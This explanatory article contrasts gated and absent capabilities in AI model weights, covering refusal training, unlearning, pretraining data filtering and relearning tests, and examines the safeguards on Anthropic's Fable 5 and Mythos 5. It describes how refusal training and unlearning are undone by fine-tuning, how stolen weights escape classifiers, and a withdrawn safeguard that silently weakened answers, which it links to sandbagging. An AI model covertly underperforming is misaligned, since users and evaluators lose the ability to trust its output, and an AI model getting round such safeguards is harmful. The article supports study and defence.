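# Refusal policies versus removing capabilities from AI model weights

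## Gated and absent capabilities, and how to tell them apart

An AI developer can restrict what people do with a model in two broad ways. It can leave an ability in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes, but keep some or all users from reaching it. This is a *gated capability*. The gate may be written rules, training that teaches the model to decline, detectors that block certain requests, or customer vetting. Or the developer can try to build a model whose weights lack the ability, by keeping the relevant material out of training or by removing what the model has already learned. If this succeeds, the ability is an *absent capability*, and removing every safeguard does not produce it. A user who types a forbidden question may see no difference, since neither model gives a useful answer.

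The distinction matters a great deal for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer can no longer keep a detector or a customer check around them after publishing the weights. It also matters for dual-use abilities, which are useful for both protective and harmful purposes. A developer can give a vaccine researcher access to a gated ability while refusing a stranger, but neither can use an ability the model lacks. Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that protection comes first.

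### What a model can do and what it will do

A large language model begins pretraining with random weights. It works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that came next a little more likely. Most of the model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of data, such as sample conversations. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely.

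A model may refuse to do something it is capable of doing. A model trained on thousands of virology papers can probably answer questions about viruses, but whether it will answer a particular question from a particular user depends mostly on post-training and the software around the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between knowledge and propensity. They suspect that filtering pretraining data works for keeping out precise scientific facts, which a model learns from a small share of documents, but works much less well for preventing toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge.

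### Where a restriction can act

Developers can first keep a capability out of a model when they choose its pretraining documents. In data exclusion (called filtering when it applies to documents), the developer removes text on a subject before the model sees it. Thorough exclusion keeps the knowledge out of the weights, but it is hard to achieve. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, was trained on English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase, and it still learned some basic French, as Rathi and Radford (2026) recount in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A filtered model may therefore retain some of the ability, and it is worth measuring how much.

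The developer also chooses the tasks for reinforcement learning and can leave out, say, exercises in breaking into computers. The model may still acquire that skill, because leaving out the exercises does not remove the knowledge the skill draws on, and practice at related tasks such as ordinary programming may carry over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document on testing and safeguards released with the model in July, reports that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and attributes its skill at them to general improvement.

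Unlearning edits a trained model's weights to try to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Whether the knowledge is gone from the weights afterwards depends on the method, and the common methods seem to leave most of it there.

The remaining restrictions leave the ability in the weights. Refusal training, which follows pretraining, teaches the model to decline certain requests. A classifier safeguard is a separate detector that reads requests, outputs or internal activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) and blocks or reroutes whatever it flags. Access rules determine which customers face these safeguards. Under trusted access, a developer lifts some safeguards for vetted users. For example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program removes blocks for approved security researchers, who can use the ability immediately only because it was already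 in the weights. The usage policy is the set of written rules on what customers may do with a model, and it changes nothing in the weights.

### How refusal training works

Refusal training usually begins with examples. The developer collects requests that the model should decline, writes a short refusal for each, and mixes in ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the written answers more probable after similar requests. Rathi and Radford did this on a small scale, using models of 1.8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) that could already hold a conversation. They trained the models to give one-sentence refusals to common health questions and normal replies to general instructions, then tested them on new questions of both kinds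 to see whether they would refuse the health questions and answer the rest.

Next, the model writes several answers to each request, and a grader, who may be a person or a second model trained on people's judgements, scores them. The grader scores refusals above working instructions when the request is dangerous, and helpful answers above refusals when it is harmless. Reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Because the model trains on its own answers, the developer can cover disguised and borderline requests for which nobody has written a good reply.

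Neither step pushes the algorithm to erase knowledge. The examples and rewards concern only the model's answer, so a model that contains the facts and declines scores the same as one that lacks them and declines. The training has to link recognising a kind of request to declining it, which probably takes much less change than dismantling the knowledge, much of which the model needs for permitted questions on the same subject. Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote at the head of their paper, call what fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" on top of the underlying capabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes post-training with human feedback as discouraging the use of unwanted abilities on common inputs while leaving the abilities intact. So refusal training affects when a model uses an ability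 far more than whether it has the ability. If the weights are open, others can undo this training with few resources.

A refusal is also poor evidence that a model has a capability, because a model that lacks it can still refuse. Rathi and Radford deleted the medical tokens from one model's pretraining text, then gave it the same refusal training as a model that had seen them. The filtered model declined new health questions about twice as often, which they attribute to it only having to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. It could not have answered the questions it declined anyway.

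### Four tests of absence

The most direct check is to test a helpful-only version of the model, which has no refusal training or other safeguards. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 5 with a simulated influence campaign, in which the model had to create accounts, post, and keep going despite bans over several simulated weeks. On the hardest setting, the helpful-only version reached median scores of 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 in two scenarios, one aimed at depressing voter turnout and one at inflaming social divisions. The fully trained version refused both, so the ability measured in these tests is present in the weights but gated. Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need a good deal of human direction.

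A low helpful-only score is harder to interpret. The testers may have failed to draw the ability out, and Anthropic calls getting the most scientific help out of a model "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers. In its biological tests, Anthropic reports the best score among several versions of the model as an estimate of the model's maximum ability. If a model has gone through unlearning, its helpful-only version may also still carry the unlearning edit, and would then fail for a reason unrelated to refusals.

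A low score also needs a comparison, because a small or badly trained model fails at many things that nobody restricted. The best comparison is an unrestricted model that is otherwise identical. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters with the same architecture, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered documents on dual-use biology out of the training text for some of them. The filtered models scored near chance on biology when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The training text was the main difference between the models, so the missing documents are the obvious explanation for the gap in biology scores.

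This comparison only works if models can't answer the questions from the options alone. On the biology benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer by seeing only the options. The unrestricted model also has to do well enough for a gap to show. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models were too weak at medical exams to show one, even when trained on all the medical text. Even when there is a gap, a matched pair can't distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, to some models trained on the unfiltered data. In ordinary testing, these models did about as badly on the biology questions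 as the filtered ones.

Supplying the missing facts helps distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that is prevented from using it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so they had lacked the facts but could still read and apply them. The models with circuit breaking kept failing even when the prompt contained the answer, which looks much more like interference than a lack of knowledge. The result also shows that removing knowledge from the weights is less useful in practice when an assistant has a search tool, because it can look up published facts that its weights lack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could use this to keep dual-use knowledge out of the weights and gate access to it, by connecting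 a database for trusted users only.

The last test measures how much data and computation it takes to bring a restricted model up to the level of its unrestricted counterpart. The model should need much less of both if its weights already hold the ability than if it has to learn the subject. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) calls these two cases eliciting and teaching, and warns that the usual measures, such as accuracy and loss curves, do not cleanly separate them, because both kinds of training improve the score as the data grows. The more informative measure is how quickly the model improves compared with a suitable baseline.

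### The recovered share

To put speeds on a common scale, let $S_r$ be the restricted model's score, $S_u$ the score of the otherwise identical unrestricted model, and $S_b$ the restricted model's score after somebody has spent a budget $b$ on training it further. The recovered share is

$$R(b) = \frac{S_b - S_r}{S_u - S_r}$$

It starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the restricted model matches the unrestricted one. The formula also works for loss, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator change sign together. It is useless when $S_u$ and $S_r$ are nearly equal, as happens when the unrestricted model is too weak to show a gap.

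The numbers in this example are invented. An unrestricted model was pretrained on 400 million tokens about some subject and scores 65% on a four-option test. Model A was pretrained on the same text and then put through unlearning, while Model B was never trained on it. Both score 25%, which is chance. A tester then trains each of them on text about the subject.

| Budget *b* (tokens, invented) | Model A: score | Model A: *R(b)* | Model B: score | Model B: *R(b)* |
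|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 million | 61% | 0.90 | 27% | 0.05 |
| 10 million | 64% | 0.98 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 100 million | 65% | 1.00 | 49% | 0.60 |
| 400 million | 65% | 1.00 | 65% | 1.00 |

One million tokens is 1/400 of the unrestricted model's training data on the subject. That is hardly enough to have taught Model A 90% of the material, so most of that 90% must already have been in the weights. Model B catches up only after training on as many tokens as the unrestricted model did, which is the amount needed to learn the subject from scratch.

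Lee and colleagues built something very close to this pair. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both Korean and English text. When both models then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one regained the language much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same English-only outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. All three had behaved alike before the Korean training, so the difference must have come from what the weights still held. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the gap in tokens for biology knowledge, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Regaining the unrestricted level took 13 million tokens after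 unlearning, 85 million after biology articles were removed, and 92 million after medicine, chemistry and earth science were removed as well.

The extra training may teach the model the same facts it is then tested on. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the supposedly forgotten facts into groups chosen so that knowing some does not help anyone guess the others. They retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 different ones. If the score on the untaught questions rises, the knowledge must have been there already. For facts from pretraining, the models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model showed after the same retraining. This figure runs higher than $R(b)$ because it does not subtract the restricted score. In the invented example, a model stuck at chance would get 25/65,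 or 38%, where its $R(b)$ is 0. Even after that subtraction, an 88% recovery means that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

An early jump in $R(b)$ is thus strong evidence that an ability was present, but a slow climb is weaker evidence that it was absent.

Some training methods make a model harder to teach than one that has never seen the material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models of up to about a billion parameters on text without its most medical documents, and at regular intervals also updated the weights to make some of the removed documents harder to predict. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens from medical papers to match an unfiltered one, while a same-sized model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. Both models had the same filtering, so the twentyfold difference reflects resistance to learning. Deeb and Roger had already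 warned that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline and is misleading when a method aims to slow fine-tuning.

The sensible baseline is a model that never saw the material, tested in the same study. Absolute token counts do not carry over from one experiment to another. Restoring a filtered model took at least 85 million tokens in Shilov and colleagues' study and 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's, but the two studies used different models, subjects and texts. Every measured $R(b)$ is a lower bound, since a more skilful attempt with the same budget might recover more.

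For a single fact, one can define absence strictly. Deeb and Roger use the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if, apart from the randomness of training, the resulting weights would be the same whichever year were correct. In their notation, $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ is the answer. This definition is harder to apply to an ability such as programming or medicine, which consists of many facts and skills, some of them shared with subjects that the developer wants to keep.

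For each filtered model, Rathi and Radford calculated how much computation an ordinary, unfiltered training run would need to predict medical text equally well. When they removed whole medical documents, their largest model matched an unfiltered run that used about a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed individual medical tokens, the fraction was about one seven-thousandth. Both models scored near chance on medical exam questions, so those scores alone would have shown little of the difference between them. Absence is a matter of degree, and a model that regains nine tenths of an ability after a small amount of further training has, for practical purposes, a gated capability, even if it scored at chance before that training.

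## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one set of weights, two levels of access

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new language model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic had started in April for organisations that defend critical software. In the system card, Anthropic states that both have the same underlying weights and that Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. This is a very clear case of a gated capability. Mythos 5 customers use the restricted ability, so we know the weights behind Fable 5 contain it without needing a retraining experiment.

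The two names refer to access settings. In its launch post, Anthropic also announced a planned version for biology researchers, which it called Mythos 5 in one place and Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards in another. Those researchers would still face the cyber safeguards, which Anthropic had lifted for the Glasswing partners. One set of weights can serve all these groups because Anthropic can switch individual safeguards on or off for each customer.

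Mythos 5 has still gone through ordinary refusal training, so it is not a helpful-only version. That training changes the weights, which the two models share, so Fable 5 has it too. Anthropic sent both models harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Fable 5 gave harmless answers 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. For most of its tests on known biological weapons, Anthropic used an earlier version without refusal training.

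### From probe to fallback

Fable 5's cyber safeguard works in two stages, followed by a handover to another model. A probe screens all traffic first. As the model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of activations, and the probe is a small detector that looks for a pattern in them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results:

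$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the activations, and training on labelled examples sets the numbers $w_1$ to $w_n$ and $b$. If $s$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the conversation. The probe adds very little computation, because the main model has to compute the activations anyway.

The probe passes flagged traffic to a classifier, a separate language model. The system combines the classifier's result with the probe's to determine whether to block the conversation. Running a second language model on every message would take a lot of compute, which is presumably why the less demanding probe comes first. To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble disguised requests, and kept adding attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which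 a model works through many steps with software tools, because these make widespread abuse possible.

After a block, Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps notify the user and have the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer in place of Fable 5. Developers who use Anthropic's API receive a refusal with a category code by default, but they can choose to have Opus 4.8 take over automatically.

Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. All of them are separate from the weights, so they work only while Anthropic controls the computers that run the model. The company acknowledges that a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, which can run without the probe and the classifiers.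 Anthropic describes breaking the cyber safeguards from outside as extremely difficult but not impossible, and expert testers made partial progress.

### What ExploitBench measures

Anthropic used ExploitBench, a public benchmark for writing exploits, to test how much offensive skill the weights contain. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, at worst to run the attacker's code on the victim's machine. The benchmark contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript and WebAssembly engine. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must write an exploit while several of the usual defences are switched on.

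ExploitBench divides the work of exploiting a bug into 16 capability flags in five tiers, whereas many older tests record only success or failure. A model earns the early flags by reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. Later flags require it to read and write memory that should be off limits, then take control of what the program does next, and finally run arbitrary code. The tiers separate the many models that can cause a crash from the few that can turn one into a usable attack. Automatic checks award the flags and replay each exploit across several random memory layouts, so a model gains nothing by hard-coding an address that worked once.

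Mythos 5 tried each vulnerability five times in each of two modes, for a total of 410 episodes. In the first mode, it had a single uninterrupted attempt of up to 300 turns. In the second, the test software prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. With all safeguards off, it captured an average of 10.44 flags in the first mode and 10.75 in the second, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8, and it reached full code execution on more than half of the vulnerabilities.

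Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 episodes, or 99.3%. This took an average of 27 turns, so the model may work on a long task for some time before they block it. The first steps of writing an exploit, such as reading a patch and compiling the program, look much like ordinary software work, so a detector that reacted to them would block many programmers.

Anthropic infers that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks from how consistently the classifiers fired in all its cyber tests. The system card gives no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The launch post reports a more direct check, in which Anthropic ran cyber evaluations with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests instead of handing them to Opus 4.8, and the model made no progress on the tasks. These evaluations did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, so they show that the safeguards block undisguised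 requests.

### The cost to harmless work

At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said that in the other sessions, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The company had tuned the classifiers conservatively to release the model sooner, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

The classifiers may flag few sessions overall, and most of those could still be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 1,000 sessions fall back to Opus 4.8 and that one of the 1,000 is a real attempt at misuse. If the classifiers catch that one, the other 39 flagged sessions are legitimate. The classifiers would have flagged some of these by mistake. They would have flagged others as intended, because Anthropic also blocks dual-use cyber work, which could help an attacker or a defender, even when an honest security researcher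 asks for it.

The restrictions affected some subjects much more than others. Fable 5 redirected most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, whereas Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer certain that blocking this narrow set was enough, partly because of a test on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without being explicitly trained for the task, and the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

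Anthropic also ran an exercise on crop disease, in which it paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave the pairs 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outscored all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist, on both scientific quality and feasibility. The sample was small, and the exercise can't show how the two groups would have compared without the model, because every pair had it. The result does suggest that the weights contain a good deal of expert-level biology, most of which Fable 5's public users could not reach.

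Users quickly noticed how broad the filters were. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions were sent to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* called the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave "What is protein?" as an example of a question that triggers them.

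The gate also complicated independent testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outside evaluators found that Fable 5 refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who missed it could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. It kept the records to detect attacks spread across many requests and to find false positives.

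### The invisible safeguard on frontier AI development

The launch post listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas covered by Fable 5's classifiers. The 319-page system card described a further safeguard, against help with building frontier language models. Unlike the others, the first version of this safeguard would be invisible to users. No other model would take over, and Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

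Anthropic's reason, first set out in a February risk report, was that it feared helping other developers more quickly build systems as risky as its own, when they might not have comparable safeguards. It was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic also wanted a technical barrier against the actors most willing to break that rule. The restricted work included pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of specialised AI chips.

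The original passage survives in quotations, including one in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Anthropic named three possible methods. *Prompt modification* changes the model's input text. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations as it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* typically trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

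Many AI researchers objected within hours. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its answers about chip design to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that gets less intelligent without his being told is "categorically misaligned". He found the cyber and biology filters frustrating but accepted them as consistent and within Anthropic's rights, since users could see them. He asked why AI research requests did not get a visible classifier too, and read the different treatment as a way to protect the company's lead. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports a related complaint from Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast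 AI. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's research, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated.

The motive is hard to determine from the safeguard itself, because a company that worried about reckless competitors and a company that simply wanted fewer competitors would both restrict help with training frontier models. Neither motive explains why the safeguard was silent, since a visible block would also have denied competitors the help.

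Anthropic gave a practical reason for the silence in a statement from its developer account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be made robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which allowed the company to ship quickly with very few false positives. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) had already guessed at a similar reason. Automated searches for a way past a safeguard rely on learning whether each attempt succeeded, and a slightly worse answer is a much weaker sign of failure than a notice.

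The essay also raises two problems with this defence. First, if silence makes a safeguard stronger, it is odd that Anthropic did not use it for cyberattacks, where misuse seems more urgent. Second, users can't report false positives they can't see. Such reports had helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise, and without them outsiders could not check that mistakes were rare or that the safeguard's scope was not growing. The essay's author and several friends who work on AI safety could not tell whether their own research would trigger the safeguard. Much of that research involves training models, so it is close to what the safeguard covers.

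Anthropic backed down on June 10, the day after the release. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cyber and biology requests did. The revised system card of June 11 describes the visible version among the model's safeguards, but still discusses the original version in a section on the model's possible welfare. The company told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In a comment under the essay, one reader reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader said the answer was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch without the notification. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of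 refusals.

### Does a weakened answer count as gating?

The silent version fits the definition of a gated capability because the ability was in the weights and the safeguard prevented some users from getting the full benefit of it. Anthropic had used Mythos 5 extensively in its daily research and engineering, so the same weights were being used to develop Anthropic's frontier models while the safeguard was meant to limit their usefulness to others.

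All three of the methods that Anthropic named are also reversible. If the company stops altering the prompt or adding the steering vector, the model computes exactly what it did before. With fine-tuning, the model that answers a flagged request would run with extra trained weights, but the original weights remain on Anthropic's servers, and detaching the extra ones would restore the original model. If a developer instead merged the two sets and published only the result, users would have only the altered weights, and it would take testing to find out how much further training could recover the ability.

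Both this safeguard and the visible fallback give the user a weaker answer, so the objection that a gate should stop people would apply to both. Opus 4.8 can write code and answer questions about biology, so a user flagged under the visible fallback still gets part of what Fable 5 could have given. But that user knows the answer is weaker, and can rephrase the request, apply for access or go to another company.

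This difference matters when testing what a model can do. A refusal is a sign that something other than ability may be limiting the model. An outside tester who asked the first version of Fable 5 to design training infrastructure might instead have received a cooperative, mediocre answer, and might reasonably have concluded that the model was mediocre at the task. Researchers call it *sandbagging* when a model deliberately performs below its real ability, and they usually worry that a misaligned model will do it for its own ends. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that here the developer would have caused the same behaviour. Silent weakening is therefore a kind of gating that ordinary tests can mistake for a missing capability. The public learned of it only because Anthropic had described it in the system card.

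### The export controls of June 2026

Two days after the reversal, access to both models ended. On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received a directive from the US Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models remained available.

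The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration, which identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It argued that other public models could find them too, and that a rule withdrawing models over such narrow failures would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. This account of the government's reasons comes from the company that the directive affected. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

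Some observers thought that Anthropic had brought the directive on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. Anthropic had told the public that Fable 5 contained abilities too dangerous for general release and that safeguards kept them out of reach. If Anthropic's account is right, the government doubted the safeguards and so treated the public model much like the restricted one. The government could hardly have had the same worry about a model whose weights lacked those abilities.

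The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter of June 30 that exports of the two models no longer required a licence (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). On July 1, Fable 5 returned for users worldwide and Mythos 5 returned for US organisations that the government had approved.

Anthropic had meanwhile added a classifier aimed at the technique Amazon had reported. It blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The fix changed the controls on access, and Fable 5 still ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, as Infosecurity Magazine noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Some routine coding and debugging would now also fall back to Opus 4.8, according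 to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2, and the verification programmes

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, also share identical weights, and the same sequence of probe, classifier and fallback separates them. In their system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 averaged 12.61 flags on ExploitBench in the mode with reminders to keep trying, and that it produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs. Fable 5.1, the public version, still passed flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. The new weights were better at attacking software, but the public was not meant to get more of that capability than before.

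The company did change which work it permits. Fable 5.1 lets any user search for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write, but blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine code of a finished program. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they look after, while attackers often have only the binary, so the rule should favour defenders. It also stops people who have innocent reasons for examining a binary.

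Anthropic also measured how often the new safeguards interrupted harmless work. It sampled cyber-related traffic from two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as those fixing known flaws or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than those of the less restricted Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the remaining gap to a deliberately wider safety margin for a more capable model. The comparison depends on which sessions the language model classified as defensive.

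The current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed on November 9 and is again a single underlying model. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cyber requests in most of the company's applications still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. The page also gives limited evidence of how much the safeguards reduce performance on other tasks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is small and may be due to chance. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic lists only Mythos 5.2's scores.

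People whose legitimate work is interrupted by the safeguards can apply to one of two verification programmes. When Mythos 5.1 came out, the Cyber Verification Program could not yet grant access to it, and Anthropic directed security researchers to Opus 5 in the meantime. By November, security teams could apply through the program for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and for advanced cyber abilities in Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The Life Sciences Verification Program is the equivalent for biology researchers.

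Companies can also benefit from the restricted ability without direct access to Mythos. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review, ran on Mythos 5.1 from that model's release. Anthropic made it available to every Enterprise plan customer, so a company that has not gone through verification can use the model to find and repair flaws in its software, but not to write exploits.

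## Filtering weapons-related text from pretraining data

The safeguards on Fable 5 work only while Anthropic runs the model on its own computers. A restriction that still holds after someone steals or publishes the weights has to change what the weights contain. Developers can first do this when they choose the pretraining text. Most work on filtering that text concerns material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, though researchers usually test their filters on less dangerous substitute subjects.

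### From keyword list to replacement text

A pretraining set can contain hundreds of millions of documents. Running a good classifier over all of them would take a lot of computation, so O'Brien and colleagues screened theirs in stages. They first used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract key terms such as "pathogen" from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. A simple program then searched every pretraining document for these terms, and documents with fewer than two of them went straight into the training set. This search needs no graphics processors and cleared 91.58% of the documents.

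A keyword list can't distinguish a laboratory study of viral transmission from a newspaper article about flu season, so in the second stage a classifier estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain the unwanted kind of biology. The pipeline removes documents that score above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues made their classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 examples. These included expert-labelled documents of both unwanted and ordinary biology, as well as general text.

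The classifier read only the flagged documents, so it used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. If those documents are of average length, running it on every document would have taken about twelve times as much, or roughly a tenth of the training computation.

The removed documents are mostly scientific, so a model trained on the rest may lack knowledge of ordinary biology as well as dangerous biology. To limit this, the developer can replace them with harmless text from related subjects. O'Brien and colleagues used documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Replacement also helps make comparisons between filtered and unfiltered models fair, since both should train on the same number of tokens.

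The researchers tested a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter removed every document containing two or more terms from the keyword list, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining (the first 500 billion tokens) and 9.36% in the final stage, which uses more specialised text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main part, but in the final stage it used the classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep. This kept nearly half of them and cut the share removed to 4.96%. Both filters lean towards removing too much.

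### Resistance to retraining

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, long enough for the unfiltered one to reach 50% on the biology part of WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored near chance on the version of the test that doesn't show the four answer options together. When the test showed all four, filtering had a weaker effect, and circuit breaking lowered scores more than filtering did. Filtering also protected less well than circuit breaking when the prompt contained 16 solved example questions.

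The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. They fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the keywords, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had generally failed within several hundred steps.

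The contrast was even clearer with harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text unrelated to dual-use biology quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not change the filtered models' scores. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, while a filtered model would still lack knowledge of dual-use biology until someone trained it on the subject.

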